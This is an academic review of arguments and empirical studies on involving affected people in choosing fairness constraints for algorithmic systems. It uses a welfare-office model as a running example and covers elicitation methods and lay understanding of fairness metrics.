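Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, hold that developers should relate to the people their systems affect as equals, which means giving them a voice and being willing to consider their needs. They also draw on Young's view that domination and oppression are the main forms of injustice, and that a good life includes helping to determine one's own actions and their conditions. They conclude that, insofar as a system shapes a group's actions, the group should govern it democratically. A welfare model can shape people's actions if they collect extra paperwork or decide not to apply because they expect an investigation. On this view, an office that chose an excellent constraint without involving the people affected would still have wronged them.

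The relational argument also has some empirical support. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment in which Lee and colleagues had an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence for the value of having a voice, but they admit that participants may instead have discovered that no better division was available. The experiment also measured only perceived fairness, which an office could raise by holding a hearing it intended to ignore. Wielinga and Buijsman rule out such a hearing because they require decision-makers to take what they hear seriously.

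Arguments from structural injustice consider more than individual decisions. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, also builds on Young and defines algorithmic injustice as a feature of a society that AI has helped to shape. It exists when that society systematically places undeserved burdens on large groups while giving others unearned benefits. This can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers use the best data they have, hospitals buy the product and doctors follow its suggestions, yet one algorithm widely used in US hospitals allocated fewer medical resources to Black patients.

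The all-affected principle applies to taxpayers as much as to applicants, whereas an argument from structural injustice supports a stronger role for disadvantaged groups. Under the structural argument, changing the constraint may not be enough, because a new one might change how wrongful flags are distributed without changing who holds power over the system.

### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people more deeply in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. Himmelreich does not oppose democratic control as such, and concludes that the administrative and executive parts of government should become more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but accept that democratising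 AI may have drawbacks. Some of Himmelreich's five objections to broad participation apply more strongly than others to a city that consults people about one constraint.

#### No legitimacy gap

Himmelreich argues that the case for participation is weak because AI creates no new demand for legitimacy. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains the reasoning. Participation takes substantial resources, so it needs a justification, such as coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives or their involvement in a cooperative system. In Himmelreich's view, AI is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as government and the courts, and any pervasive effects come from the underlying social structures.

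Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people cannot opt out of AI once medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. That argument is too broad, because it would also apply to electricity, which people cannot easily opt out of either, though few of them want to help design the grid. Their other reply suits fairness constraints better. Designers build values into a system, including a definition of fairness that affects specific groups, so it is a mistake to attribute the effects to society alone.

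The case for public participation in a welfare model hardly depends on either reply. The state investigates people and can withhold their income, so it already owes them a legitimate procedure, and a constraint that determines who gets investigated is part of that procedure. The objection is much more persuasive against public participation in designing a music recommender.

#### Redundancy

Himmelreich also argues that participation overlaps with existing governance, because legislatures, courts and regulators already control what organisations may do with algorithms. Binns answered a similar objection to public reason in 2017, arguing that legislators cannot anticipate every way a system might evolve, and that an organisation that has to spell out its goals and constraints may discover legal violations nobody had noticed. The A-level case strengthens this answer, because the algorithm complied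 with the law and the public still rejected its distribution of grades.

How far the objection applies depends on what existing institutions have already decided. If a council committee has debated the constraint in public and heard from applicants, a new citizens' panel may add little. But a parliament does not decide, by prohibiting discrimination, whether two false positive rates must be equal or may differ by five percentage points. If no elected body has considered that choice, consulting people about it does not repeat earlier work. The council might still be the right body to hold the consultation. Pamuk lists legislative scrutiny and public hearings among the suitable forums, alongside deliberative bodies and protest.

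#### Cost

Participation takes money and time, and Himmelreich argues that these demands create injustices of their own. This could happen, for example, if poor applicants had to attend unpaid meetings. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation has serious drawbacks, including the risk of less well-informed decisions. They answer that representative groups can take part instead of everybody, and that participation is worth the drawbacks when it gives people real power. By the same reasoning, a consultation that the office ignores is not worthwhile even if it takes little money, since the participants give up their time for nothing.

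A welfare model may use dozens of variables, and its designers make many technical choices each time they retrain it. Asking the public about all of them would exhaust the participants and delay the benefit. But the limit on wrongful investigations is a single decision that could stand for several years. For a decision like this, the burden of participation is a reason to pay people and consult them only occasionally, rather than exclude them.

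#### Moral blind spots

According to Himmelreich, democratising AI is "morally myopic" because it produces popular oversights and moral problems of its own. If group a were a small minority, a majority of residents might accept the office investigating one in five of group a's honest members. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* argues that community-based approaches bring in local knowledge and so produce less harmful systems, if organisers choose carefully who participates and in which decisions. Local knowledge may correct an oversight, but it does not stop a majority that understands the harm and accepts it.

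Wielinga and Buijsman respond to the problem of a self-interested majority by arguing that a fair procedure does not guarantee justice. In their relational theory, the outcome must also be compatible with people relating to one another as equals. Full acceptability imposes a similar limit, since a majority's convenience cannot override the strongest claim against it. Both responses require limits on participants' authority.

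Narrowing the consultation to one constraint does not weaken this objection. People asked to compare the error rates of two groups may even be more likely to overlook applicants with unusual circumstances in both groups. An office that takes the objection seriously would ensure that the groups most at risk are well represented, and would rule out some options in advance, such as equalising the rates merely by investigating a larger number of honest people.

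#### The wrong remedy

Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt calls for it. Lin replies that Himmelreich examines only one form of democratisation, direct and broad participation in governance, and that other forms include deliberation among representatives. But Lin also finds that some forms do little about injustice or even perpetuate it. Calling a practice democratic can become "democracy washing", which protects the practice from the scrutiny it needs.

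Young's theory supports a more direct reply when the injustice is domination. If excluding people from a decision is itself a way of dominating them, then including them removes at least part of the wrong. Participation is a less obvious remedy for poverty or for prejudice in the data. Himmelreich's objection therefore limits what consulting people about a constraint can achieve. Consultation might reduce the number of honest applicants under investigation, but those applicants would still depend on the benefit just as much.

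### Participation without power

Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that advocates have put too much emphasis on participation. They rely on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation". On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. In the middle, officials consult people but give their views little weight, which Arnstein called tokenism. On the highest rungs, citizens share decisions with the authorities, receive delegated power or control the whole process. Maas and Moreno Inglés hold that participation has its full intrinsic value only on these rungs. Real control would also require that people could refuse a system altogether, an option organisers often leave off the agenda.

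They therefore want new regulation and external audits to give participation "teeth", and they propose exploring other models of ownership for AI production. *To Democratize Algorithms* likewise treats the problem as unequal power within existing democratic institutions. It calls for processes that would give oppressed groups the power to resist algorithms that reinforce their subordination.

By Arnstein's standard, most consultations about a fairness constraint would count as tokenism, because the office could listen and then do what it had already planned. Accountability for reasonableness would make that harder by requiring the office to publish its reasons, answer challenges and submit to an outside body that enforces both duties. Applicants would gain some influence over the decision, but the office would still make it. Himmelreich could accept much of this as a way of making administration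 more democratic. Maas and Moreno Inglés would want the applicants, or people who represent them, to be able to reject the welfare model as well.

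## How can one person's judgement be turned into a constraint?

An office that gave applicants a say would still have to translate their views into a mathematical constraint. A model cannot optimise for "leave honest people alone", and few applicants could name the largest gap in false positive rates they would accept. Elicitation means drawing out a person's judgement in a form precise enough to compute with. Researchers usually ask people to compare concrete options and infer the numbers from their answers.

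Three methods differ in what people compare. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, show people two individuals to compare. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, ask them to compare two classifiers (models that sort cases into categories such as "flag" and "pass"). Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, begin with the results a policy would have.

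| | The person compares | The answers determine |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Two individuals | Which people the model must treat alike or in a certain order |
| Hiranandani and colleagues | Two classifiers, described by their error rates in each group | Weights on errors and on gaps between groups |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | The results of different policies | A price on unequal spending |

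Only the comparison of individuals produces constraints in the strict sense. The other two methods produce weights, which penalize disparity but don't rule out any amount of it. An office that wanted a cap could find the best system under a person's weights and use the disparity that remains as the cap.

### Comparing two people

In Jung and colleagues' method, a respondent sees two people's records and says whether the model must treat them alike, must treat the first at least as well as the second, must treat the second at least as well as the first, or may treat them differently without any constraint. The researchers assume that people often cannot explain their idea of fairness but can recognise unfairness in a particular case. The method builds on Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness but doesn't need a numerical distance between people.

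Write h(x) = 1 if a model gives applicant x the better outcome, which in the welfare example means passing the application without an investigation, and h(x) = 0 if it does not. Training produces a mixture D of several models, from which the office draws one at random, so E[h(x)] is the applicant's chance of passing. The learning problem is:

minimise err(D)

subject to E[h(x_i)] − E[h(x_j)] ≤ γ + α_ij for every ordered pair (i, j)

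and (1/|A|) × Σ w_ij α_ij ≤ η

Here w_ij is the share of respondents who want applicant j to do at least as well as applicant i, and |A| is the number of ordered pairs they judged. The tolerance γ applies to every pair, α_ij is the amount by which a pair exceeds it, and η limits the average excess.

Take four past applications. Anna and Carla filled in the form correctly, while Bram and Dirk made serious errors. A respondent who doesn't know this says that the office should treat Anna and Bram alike, because both have irregular earnings, and that it should treat Carla at least as well as Dirk. If the model can give each applicant any chance of passing, these are optimal solutions:

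| Chance of passing | No constraints | Exact constraints (γ = 0, η = 0) | γ = 0.2, η = 0 | γ = 0, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Bram (faulty) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Carla (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirk (faulty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error rate | 0% | 25% | 20% | 15% |

The constraint on Carla and Dirk doesn't reduce accuracy, because the most accurate model already favours Carla. The constraint on Anna and Bram reduces it substantially, because only one of them filled in the form correctly. In the last column, two pairs make four ordered pairs, so η = 0.1 permits a total excess of 0.4, and the solution uses all of it for Anna's advantage over Bram. If the respondent had put Dirk ahead of Carla instead, no model could have met both constraints exactly and been more accurate than a coin toss.

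Passing both Anna and Bram would also give an error rate of 25%, as would investigating both. Jung and colleagues deliberately ask only about relative treatment and leave the learning algorithm to determine which outcome is correct. A respondent therefore cannot say that the office should leave Anna alone, and an office that investigated everyone would satisfy every constraint of this kind.

To solve the problem for thousands of applicants, the researchers set up a game between two procedures, an auditor and a learner. The auditor assigns a penalty to each constraint and raises it while the current model violates that constraint. The learner then trains a new model to minimise its errors plus the penalties. For example, a high penalty on Anna's advantage over Bram raises the total for passing Anna and lowers it for passing Bram. After many rounds, the method mixes all the learner's models.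 Jung and colleagues proved that the mixture comes close to the lowest possible error and nearly satisfies the constraints. Halving the permitted shortfall in accuracy takes about four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the learner always finds the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties, which real training software can only approximate.

They also proved that, with enough applicants and enough judged pairs, the average violation among new pairs of people, whom no respondent has judged, will probably be close to the average in the sample. The numbers needed depend on how complex the models are. Particular pairs may still have large violations. The result also requires far more answers than one person is likely to give, and for 50 pairs the formula gives no useful assurance.

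In an experiment using ProPublica's COMPAS data, the researchers showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each. The descriptions included sex, age, race and criminal history but not whether the person was arrested again. The students said only whether the two defendants deserved equal treatment, so the experiment did not test the one-sided answers. Together they specified 1,432 constraints.

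The researchers then trained models for each student separately. Without constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the time. For some students, accepting slightly more error greatly reduced unfairness. For others, reducing violations in effect meant replacing more and more of the model's predictions with coin tosses. Students who named more constraints generally ended up with less accurate models, with a correlation of 0.69 at γ = 0.3. But error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points among students who named about 16 constraints, so an office could get very different models by asking different people.

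When the researchers pooled all the constraints, they could match the accuracy of the unconstrained model while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the conflict with accuracy. An office could use η to give up those constraints, but those might be the ones that respondents cared about most. The weight w_ij records how many people want a constraint, not how strongly.

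Jung and colleagues measured these results on their training data. They also warn against drawing policy conclusions about COMPAS from students whom the tool did not affect.

### Comparing two systems

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced the idea of inferring a person's priorities from choices between classifiers, and Hiranandani and colleagues added fairness. They assume that the person judges a system by its total cost, which combines errors with gaps between groups. For two groups and two possible outcomes, the cost is:

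Ψ = (1 − λ) × (u₁ FPR + u₂ FNR) + λ × (v₁ |FPR_a − FPR_b| + v₂ |FNR_a − FNR_b|)

The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of faulty applications that the office misses, or 1 − TPR. The weights u₁ and u₂ set the relative importance of the two kinds of error, and v₁ and v₂ do the same for the two kinds of gap. In each pair, the squares of the weights add up to one. The number λ, between zero and one, sets the importance of disparity relative to error.

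A single answer can narrow the range for λ. Suppose a resident considers both kinds of error equally bad and objects only to a gap in false positive rates, so that u₁ = u₂ = 0.71, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. Across both groups, the welfare office's original threshold gives a false positive rate of 11%, a false negative rate of 20% and a gap of 15 percentage points. The tighter threshold for group a gives 5%, 41% and no gap. The costs are therefore:

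original threshold: (1 − λ) × 0.22 + λ × 0.15

tighter threshold: (1 − λ) × 0.33

The two are equal when λ is about 0.42. If the resident prefers the tighter threshold, λ must be higher, and the next question can compare systems whose costs are equal at some higher value. This is a binary search: each round of questions halves the remaining range.

In practice the other weights are unknown too, so Hiranandani and colleagues search in three stages:

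1. They offer only classifiers with the same error rates in every group. Disparity is then zero, and the answers depend only on u₁ and u₂.
2. They assign one group a classifier that flags everybody or nobody. This settles which group has the higher rate, removes the absolute values from the formula and lets them find v₁ and v₂.
3. They give all groups except one a classifier that guesses at random, and vary the remaining group's error rates to find λ.

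The search is mathematically neat, but it requires people to judge systems that no office would run, such as one that investigates everyone in group b.

It also requires many answers. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, though extra precision adds few questions because each round halves the range. The formula from the researchers' experiments gives about 550 comparisons for two outcomes and two groups at a tolerance of 0.001. A single pass of each search should be enough in such a small case, but it would still take about 170. For five outcomes and five groups, the largest case they tried, the formula gives tens of thousands.

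They could try such cases because they simulated the respondents. For each combination of two to five outcomes and groups, they generated 100 random sets of weights, answered the questions according to those weights, and recovered the weights closely from the answers. On four real datasets, the recovered weights ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the true weights did, and matched that ranking better than standard metrics. These results confirm that the search works for anyone whose preferences fit the formula, but a simulation can't show whether real people's preferences fit it.

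The first test with real people did not cover fairness. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to compare systems for diagnosing cancer, then gave each person 15 more comparisons as a check. The weights inferred from the first comparisons predicted between 73% and 100% of a person's answers in the check, and more than 85% for nine of the ten. Depending on the person, the weights implied that a missed cancer was 1.8 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm. In interviews, everyone knew which mistake was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence by how much. This supports asking people for comparisons instead of numbers. However, Ali and colleagues did not test a rival method, so it is unclear how good the predictions were.

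### Comparing consequences

Consequentialism is roughly the view that only outcomes matter. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) use it to criticise common definitions of algorithmic fairness. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn a similar view into a method. They ask what people want a policy to achieve, then search for the policy that best achieves it within the budget.

Their example is a hypothetical programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. A client who misses a hearing may face an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail. The obvious policy, offering rides wherever each dollar raises attendance most, favours clients who live near the courthouse because their rides are cheaper. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. The researchers analysed 22,283 cases, assuming that rides cost $5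 per mile and that everyone offered one would attend. With a budget of about $80,000, the policy would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

A policymaker might accept lower attendance in return for more equal spending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues express this as a utility for each policy π:

U(π) = average value of outcomes − Σ λ_g × |average spending in group g − average spending overall|

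If the value of an outcome is only whether the client attends, λ_g = 0.004 means that a one-dollar departure from average spending in group g is as bad as four more missed hearings per thousand clients. The value can also reflect other factors, such as a higher priority for clients who often meet the police and are therefore more likely to be arrested on a warrant.

To find the best policy, the researchers divide clients into types and solve for each type's probability of getting a ride. Average value and total spending are weighted sums of those probabilities. The absolute values are not weighted sums, so the researchers replace each one with an extra variable that must be at least as large as the gap in either direction. The result is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly. They solved one with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions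 in a second or two.

They also surveyed 136 people selected to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The survey described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. Respondents saw how many people would attend court under different divisions of the rides and picked the division they preferred. The great majority gave up some attendance to provide more rides for Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half of the rides on average, but opinions within each party varied so widely that party would have been a poor guide to a respondent's preference.

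Each choice corresponds to the range of values for λ that make the chosen division the best one available. The researchers did not calculate these ranges from the answers. The survey was about shares of rides rather than shares of spending, and the researchers chose λ = 0.004 themselves for their later simulation. The study therefore tests asking people and computing a policy separately, but does not test using people's answers to set the policy.

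The simulation also addressed the problem that an office usually doesn't know in advance whom a ride would help. The office could run a randomised trial to find out, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues proved how many clients would be enough to learn a policy close to the best one. That number is the same with or without the equity term, because the office can calculate how a policy divides its spending without knowing how well the rides work.

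In simulations with 1,000 clients, two adaptive methods, which shift resources as results come in, did better than a conventional trial during and after the experiment. One of them spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average when λ was zero, and $2.21 less when λ was 0.004. The guarantee is relative to the given utility function, so it would still hold if λ misrepresented what people wanted.

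The same approach would suit the welfare office. An interviewer could find out what people think of the tighter threshold for group a without mentioning false positive rates, by asking whether sparing one honest person an investigation is worth missing two more errors.

### Choices fixed in advance and inconsistent answers

Jung and colleagues give the respondent the most freedom to define fairness, since nobody has to choose a metric or a protected attribute beforehand. But the designer decides which facts about each person to show. A student who thought a defendant's housing mattered could not consider it, because the COMPAS records did not include it.

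The comparison of classifiers requires the designer to fix much more in advance. The designer must list the groups, which cannot overlap, and the penalty must rise in proportion to each gap between them. The formula cannot represent someone who would tolerate a gap of five percentage points but nothing larger. In the court study, the designer chooses the actions, the outcomes and the form of the penalty. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants might reduce jail time more simply and effectively than rides would, but their respondents could only choose how to divide up the rides.

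The methods also differ in how they handle contradictory answers. Suppose a respondent wants Anna to do at least as well as Bram, Bram at least as well as Carla, and Carla at least as well as Anna. Jung and colleagues accept such answers, and the only way to satisfy them exactly is to give all three the same chance. A solution always exists, because a model that treats everyone identically violates none of these constraints. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a mistake from a sincere view, so it treats an accidental contradiction as a requirement for equality.

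Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers only when the respondent considers two classifiers almost equally good. Their guarantee doesn't cover a careless answer to an easy question, which could make the search discard the half of the range that contains the true weight. The court survey asked each person for only one choice, so it could not have revealed an inconsistency.

Treating inconsistency as noise is a fourth option. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 people to choose the better of two invented job-matching models, 20 times each. They assumed that every person values a model by a weighted sum V of seven metrics, three of which concern fairness, and usually but not always picks the one with the higher value:

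Pr(choose model 1) = exp(V₁) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)]

The researchers then estimate the weights that make a person's 20 answers most likely. An odd answer shifts the estimate a little instead of misdirecting a search. But 20 answers are few for estimating seven weights, particularly when metrics such as accuracy and precision often rise together. The sample was also 89% white and 3% African American, although two of the fairness metrics compared Black and white applicants.

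### Letting people write the criterion

All these methods infer a rule from a person's choices, and the person may never see the rule. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues instead had 18 people without AI training write their own criteria for a credit-rating model. Participants first explained in everyday language what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard metrics as examples and gave them a tool for choosing groups, combining metrics, inventing new ones and setting the largest violation they would accept. One participant's metric was the chance of a good rating for foreign workers who really were good credit risks but had paid late in the past. Participants could also make rules about the process, for example that gender should contribute nothing to the rating.

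Participants could check a criterion before it was used and see how the model performed against it. This gave them more control than a hidden weight would, but it also took longer, at about 95 minutes a session. The examples may have steered people towards familiar metrics, although feedback from the pilot suggested otherwise. When the tool could not express an idea, the researchers helped structure it and wrote the code on the spot, and the participant confirmed the result. The sessions produced tests for an existing model. An office would still need a method like that of Jung and colleagues to train a new model under the criteria.

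A language model might make such sessions cheaper by taking over some of the interviewing and coding, but using one to answer in people's place would be riskier. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models and people matched scenarios about dividing scarce goods. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did, behaved more selfishly and were sensitive to how the researchers framed the information. Fine-tuning them on existing datasets did little to align their judgements with people's. An office that replaced its respondents with a language model could therefore set a stricter constraint than the people affected would have chosen, which would reduce accuracy.

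## Do people understand the choice, and what do they choose?

Every method of eliciting preferences assumes that people know roughly what the option they prefer would do. If applicants misread the welfare office's question, even a precise calculation from their answers could produce a constraint that none of them wanted.

### Understanding a rule

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, presented fairness metrics as rules that a decision-maker had to follow. In their first online survey, 147 US adults read a plain-language version of demographic parity and answered nine questions about it, including whether the rule always lets a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The average score was 6.2 out of 9, and scores did not differ by whether the rule concerned hiring, employee awards or a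 student art project.

In the second survey, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules (demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates), this time with drawings of the applicants. The average score was 53% after the researchers dropped questions that did not measure understanding consistently. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so people could have earned a good part of that score by guessing. People with a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school.

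The rule about false negatives was the hardest to understand. It requires that qualified men and qualified women be rejected at the same rate, and several participants could not see why a manager would reject qualified people at all. The hiring story may have caused some of this difficulty, since it is easier to see why a welfare office would miss some faulty applications.

Some people also replaced the rule with their own idea of fairness. In the first survey, the 57 participants who admitted doing so at least in part scored less than 5 out of 9 on average, while those who applied only the rule averaged 7.1. They were also worse at explaining the rule, so Saha and colleagues think they had failed to understand it rather than disliked it. People who understood a rule tended to like it less, though this link was very weak in the second survey. If an office treats a lack of complaints as consent,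 that consent might come mostly from people who did not understand the explanation. Asking people whether they understood would not help much, because participants' confidence in the second survey was unrelated to their scores.

Practice with a well-designed tool improves understanding surprisingly little. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers tested a dashboard developed with human resources experts. It showed four fairness metrics for an algorithm that suggests vacancies, using 10,000 invented candidates with built-in age, gender and language fluency biases. Participants took a tutorial, answered nine questions, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and answered the same questions again. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%.

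Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute they chose. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming an attribute ("gender") instead of a group ("female"), and 14 were wrong. People who spent longer on the task did better, but people who understood the metrics better did not. The dashboard shows the worst scores at a glance, so participants could find the disadvantaged group without knowing what the scores meant. Finding that group may be enough to report a problem, but choosing between equal false positive rates and predictive parity requires understanding the metrics.

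Confidence was again a poor indicator of understanding. It correlated more strongly with participants' prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their understanding (0.26). The 28 people who singled out the page of explanations as especially helpful scored no higher than the rest.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks that trigger further explanation, and giving more weight to people who understand better. This weighting has a serious drawback if education predicts comprehension, as Saha and colleagues found, because it would shift influence from people with little schooling to graduates. People with little schooling may be a large share of those a welfare model is used to assess.

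### The first surveys of preferences

Early surveys avoided the problem of definitions by asking people to judge examples. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Participants saw up to 20 pairs of algorithms, with each algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes for ten people, and said which algorithm in each pair was more discriminatory. A program chose each new pair to find out which of four metrics best explained the person's answers: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal shares of flags that were mistaken. Demographic parity was the best fit for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario.

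The format probably favored demographic parity. The two algorithms in a pair were always equally accurate, so people never had to give up accuracy for equality. Demographic parity is also the only one of the four metrics that a person can check by counting predictions alone. In a smaller test with a menu showing all four disparities, demographic parity fit the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario.

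In a separate question, more equality meant less accuracy. One algorithm was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, a second for 90% and 92%, and a third for 86% of both. More participants chose the first when the task was screening for skin cancer than when it was predicting flu symptoms, and Srivastava and colleagues concluded that accuracy matters more when the stakes are high. But the third algorithm was less accurate than the other two for women as well as men, so someone could care a great deal about equality and still reject it.

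Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked people to rate the fairness of three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants: giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional division gives about $31,800 to the first applicant and $18,200 to the second. The 200 people in the first experiment and the 1,800 in the second generally rated the proportional division the fairest. The second experiment also stated each applicant's race. When the repayment rates were far apart, participants rated giving everything to the stronger applicant as fairer than an equal split, but only if that applicant was black. The researchers interpreted this as some support for affirmative action. The preference for proportional division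 is hard to apply to a welfare model that selects people for investigation, because an investigation can't be divided between people as money can.

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises such surveys for assuming that people are good judges of what is actually fair. This objection is strong against Srivastava and colleagues, who argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. It is weaker against Wong's proposal, in which people deserve a say because the decision affects them, whether or not they are experts on fairness.

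### People closer to the decision

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews of about 90 minutes each with eight people from social work programmes and four parents. The participants explored synthetic data modelled on a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, then judged three fairness criteria for each of five attributes, such as the child's age and the family's race. They supported equalized odds in 67% of cases, demographic parity in 43% and leaving the attribute out of the model in 42%. Several opposed demographic parity because they expected the real risk to differ between groups, especially between younger and older children.

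Participants interpreted the question behind these percentages in different ways. Some thought it asked whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair, and others whether equal rates were necessary. A third group thought it asked whether somebody should force the rates to be equal, which one parent called "manipulating the situation". A constraint does force the rates to be equal, so a "yes" from the first group would not amount to approval of one. Support for equalized odds was also conditional, because participants generally did not want to achieve it by making the algorithm less accurate for the group it served better.

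In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) avoided this ambiguity by describing results. They worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food benefits and advertises to find applicants. In San Diego County, reaching a Spanish speaker costs more than reaching an English speaker. In the more expensive of two real scenarios, spending a day's entire budget on the English campaign would bring in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers. Moving a fifth of the money to the Spanish campaign would bring in 30 and 5, and moving all of it would bring in 7 and 13.

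Spanish speakers make up 23% of the county's adults in poverty. The researchers estimate that matching that share among applicants would reduce daily applications from 39 to about 31. In a survey of 1,532 Americans, respondents generally preferred to give up some applications so that more Spanish speakers would apply. This preference held across age, gender, race and political affiliation. In the court-transport survey by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, most people likewise gave up some attendance for a more equal division of rides.

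### Different metrics for different attributes

The most detailed study of what people choose for themselves is *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 30 people without AI training as potential subjects of a credit-rating model. Most were young, and 29 had a university degree. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants examined a model's ratings of 200 loan applicants and chose the attributes on which it should not discriminate. They paired each attribute with one of eight standard metrics or a metric of their own, and set the largest violation they would accept. They could then reorder their priorities.

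Luo and colleagues included 26 of the 30 participants in their analysis. The other four did not want to compare outcomes between groups. They thought a model was fair if it used the right information to judge whether somebody could afford a loan. An office that only let people choose from a list of metrics could not have recorded that view.

The 26 people chose about six attributes each. The most common were gender and being a foreign worker, which 21 people each chose, followed by age, which 20 chose. But 15 people also chose having a registered telephone and 12 chose the number of dependents, although the law protects neither. Several explained that such facts revealed little about creditworthiness or that the model should not judge people's choices.

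Twenty participants chose different metrics for different attributes. For age, they most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant's rating stay the same if only the attribute changes. One participant reasoned that changing a person's age should not change the result. For foreign workers, they most often chose equalized odds, because they wanted to protect both good and bad credit risks from unequal treatment. For dependents, three people chose conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as savings. No participant chose plain demographic parity for any attribute.

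In 28 of the 128 pairings, participants defined a metric themselves, usually by combining two standard ones. One participant wrongly assumed that a model that met counterfactual fairness would also meet consistency, which requires similar people to get similar ratings. A model can ignore gender completely and still treat two very similar applicants differently because they fall on opposite sides of its threshold.

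The limits were strict, though each average comes from only a few people:

| Attribute | Metric | People who chose the pair | Average limit on the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds | 5 | 3.2% |
| Dependents | Conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.5% |
| Telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6% |

Luo and colleagues contrast these numbers with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. The comparison is not straightforward, partly because the 20% comes from the four-fifths rule, which limits a ratio. A bank that approved 10% of one group and 8% of another would barely pass that rule, even though the gap is only two percentage points. The limits also mean different things for different metrics, since 5% may be a gap between two groups' rates or the share of individuals whose rating would change.

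The wording of the question encouraged strictness. The researchers explained that 0% meant a perfectly fair result and a higher number meant accepting more unfairness, but they did not mention that a lower number might make the model less accurate. Thirteen participants still allowed some unfairness, some because they doubted that perfect fairness was practical.

Before the last task, the researchers told participants that metrics can conflict and a model cannot satisfy all of them. Ten of the 26 then changed their priorities. Most moved a single attribute, usually within their top three, and one replaced credit history with age. The typical reason was that an attribute now seemed less relevant to lending.

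### Why the answers differ

Support for demographic parity ranges from 80% of participants in the crime scenario to none in the credit study. Much of this gap comes from differences in which metrics were offered. Srivastava and colleagues tested only metrics that compare groups, whereas participants in the credit study could also choose metrics about individuals, and often did. *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of group negotiation, also offered both kinds. When its 18 participants chose on their own, there was no consensus on either kind.

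People's choices also depend on the kind of decision involved. Participants in the child welfare interviews rejected equal rates for different ages because they believed that younger children faced greater danger. Participants in the food-benefit survey had to decide only how many applications to give up for a more equal share, not whether one group deserved help more. They could see what they would give up and chose a compromise, while participants in the credit study could not see this and set limits close to zero.

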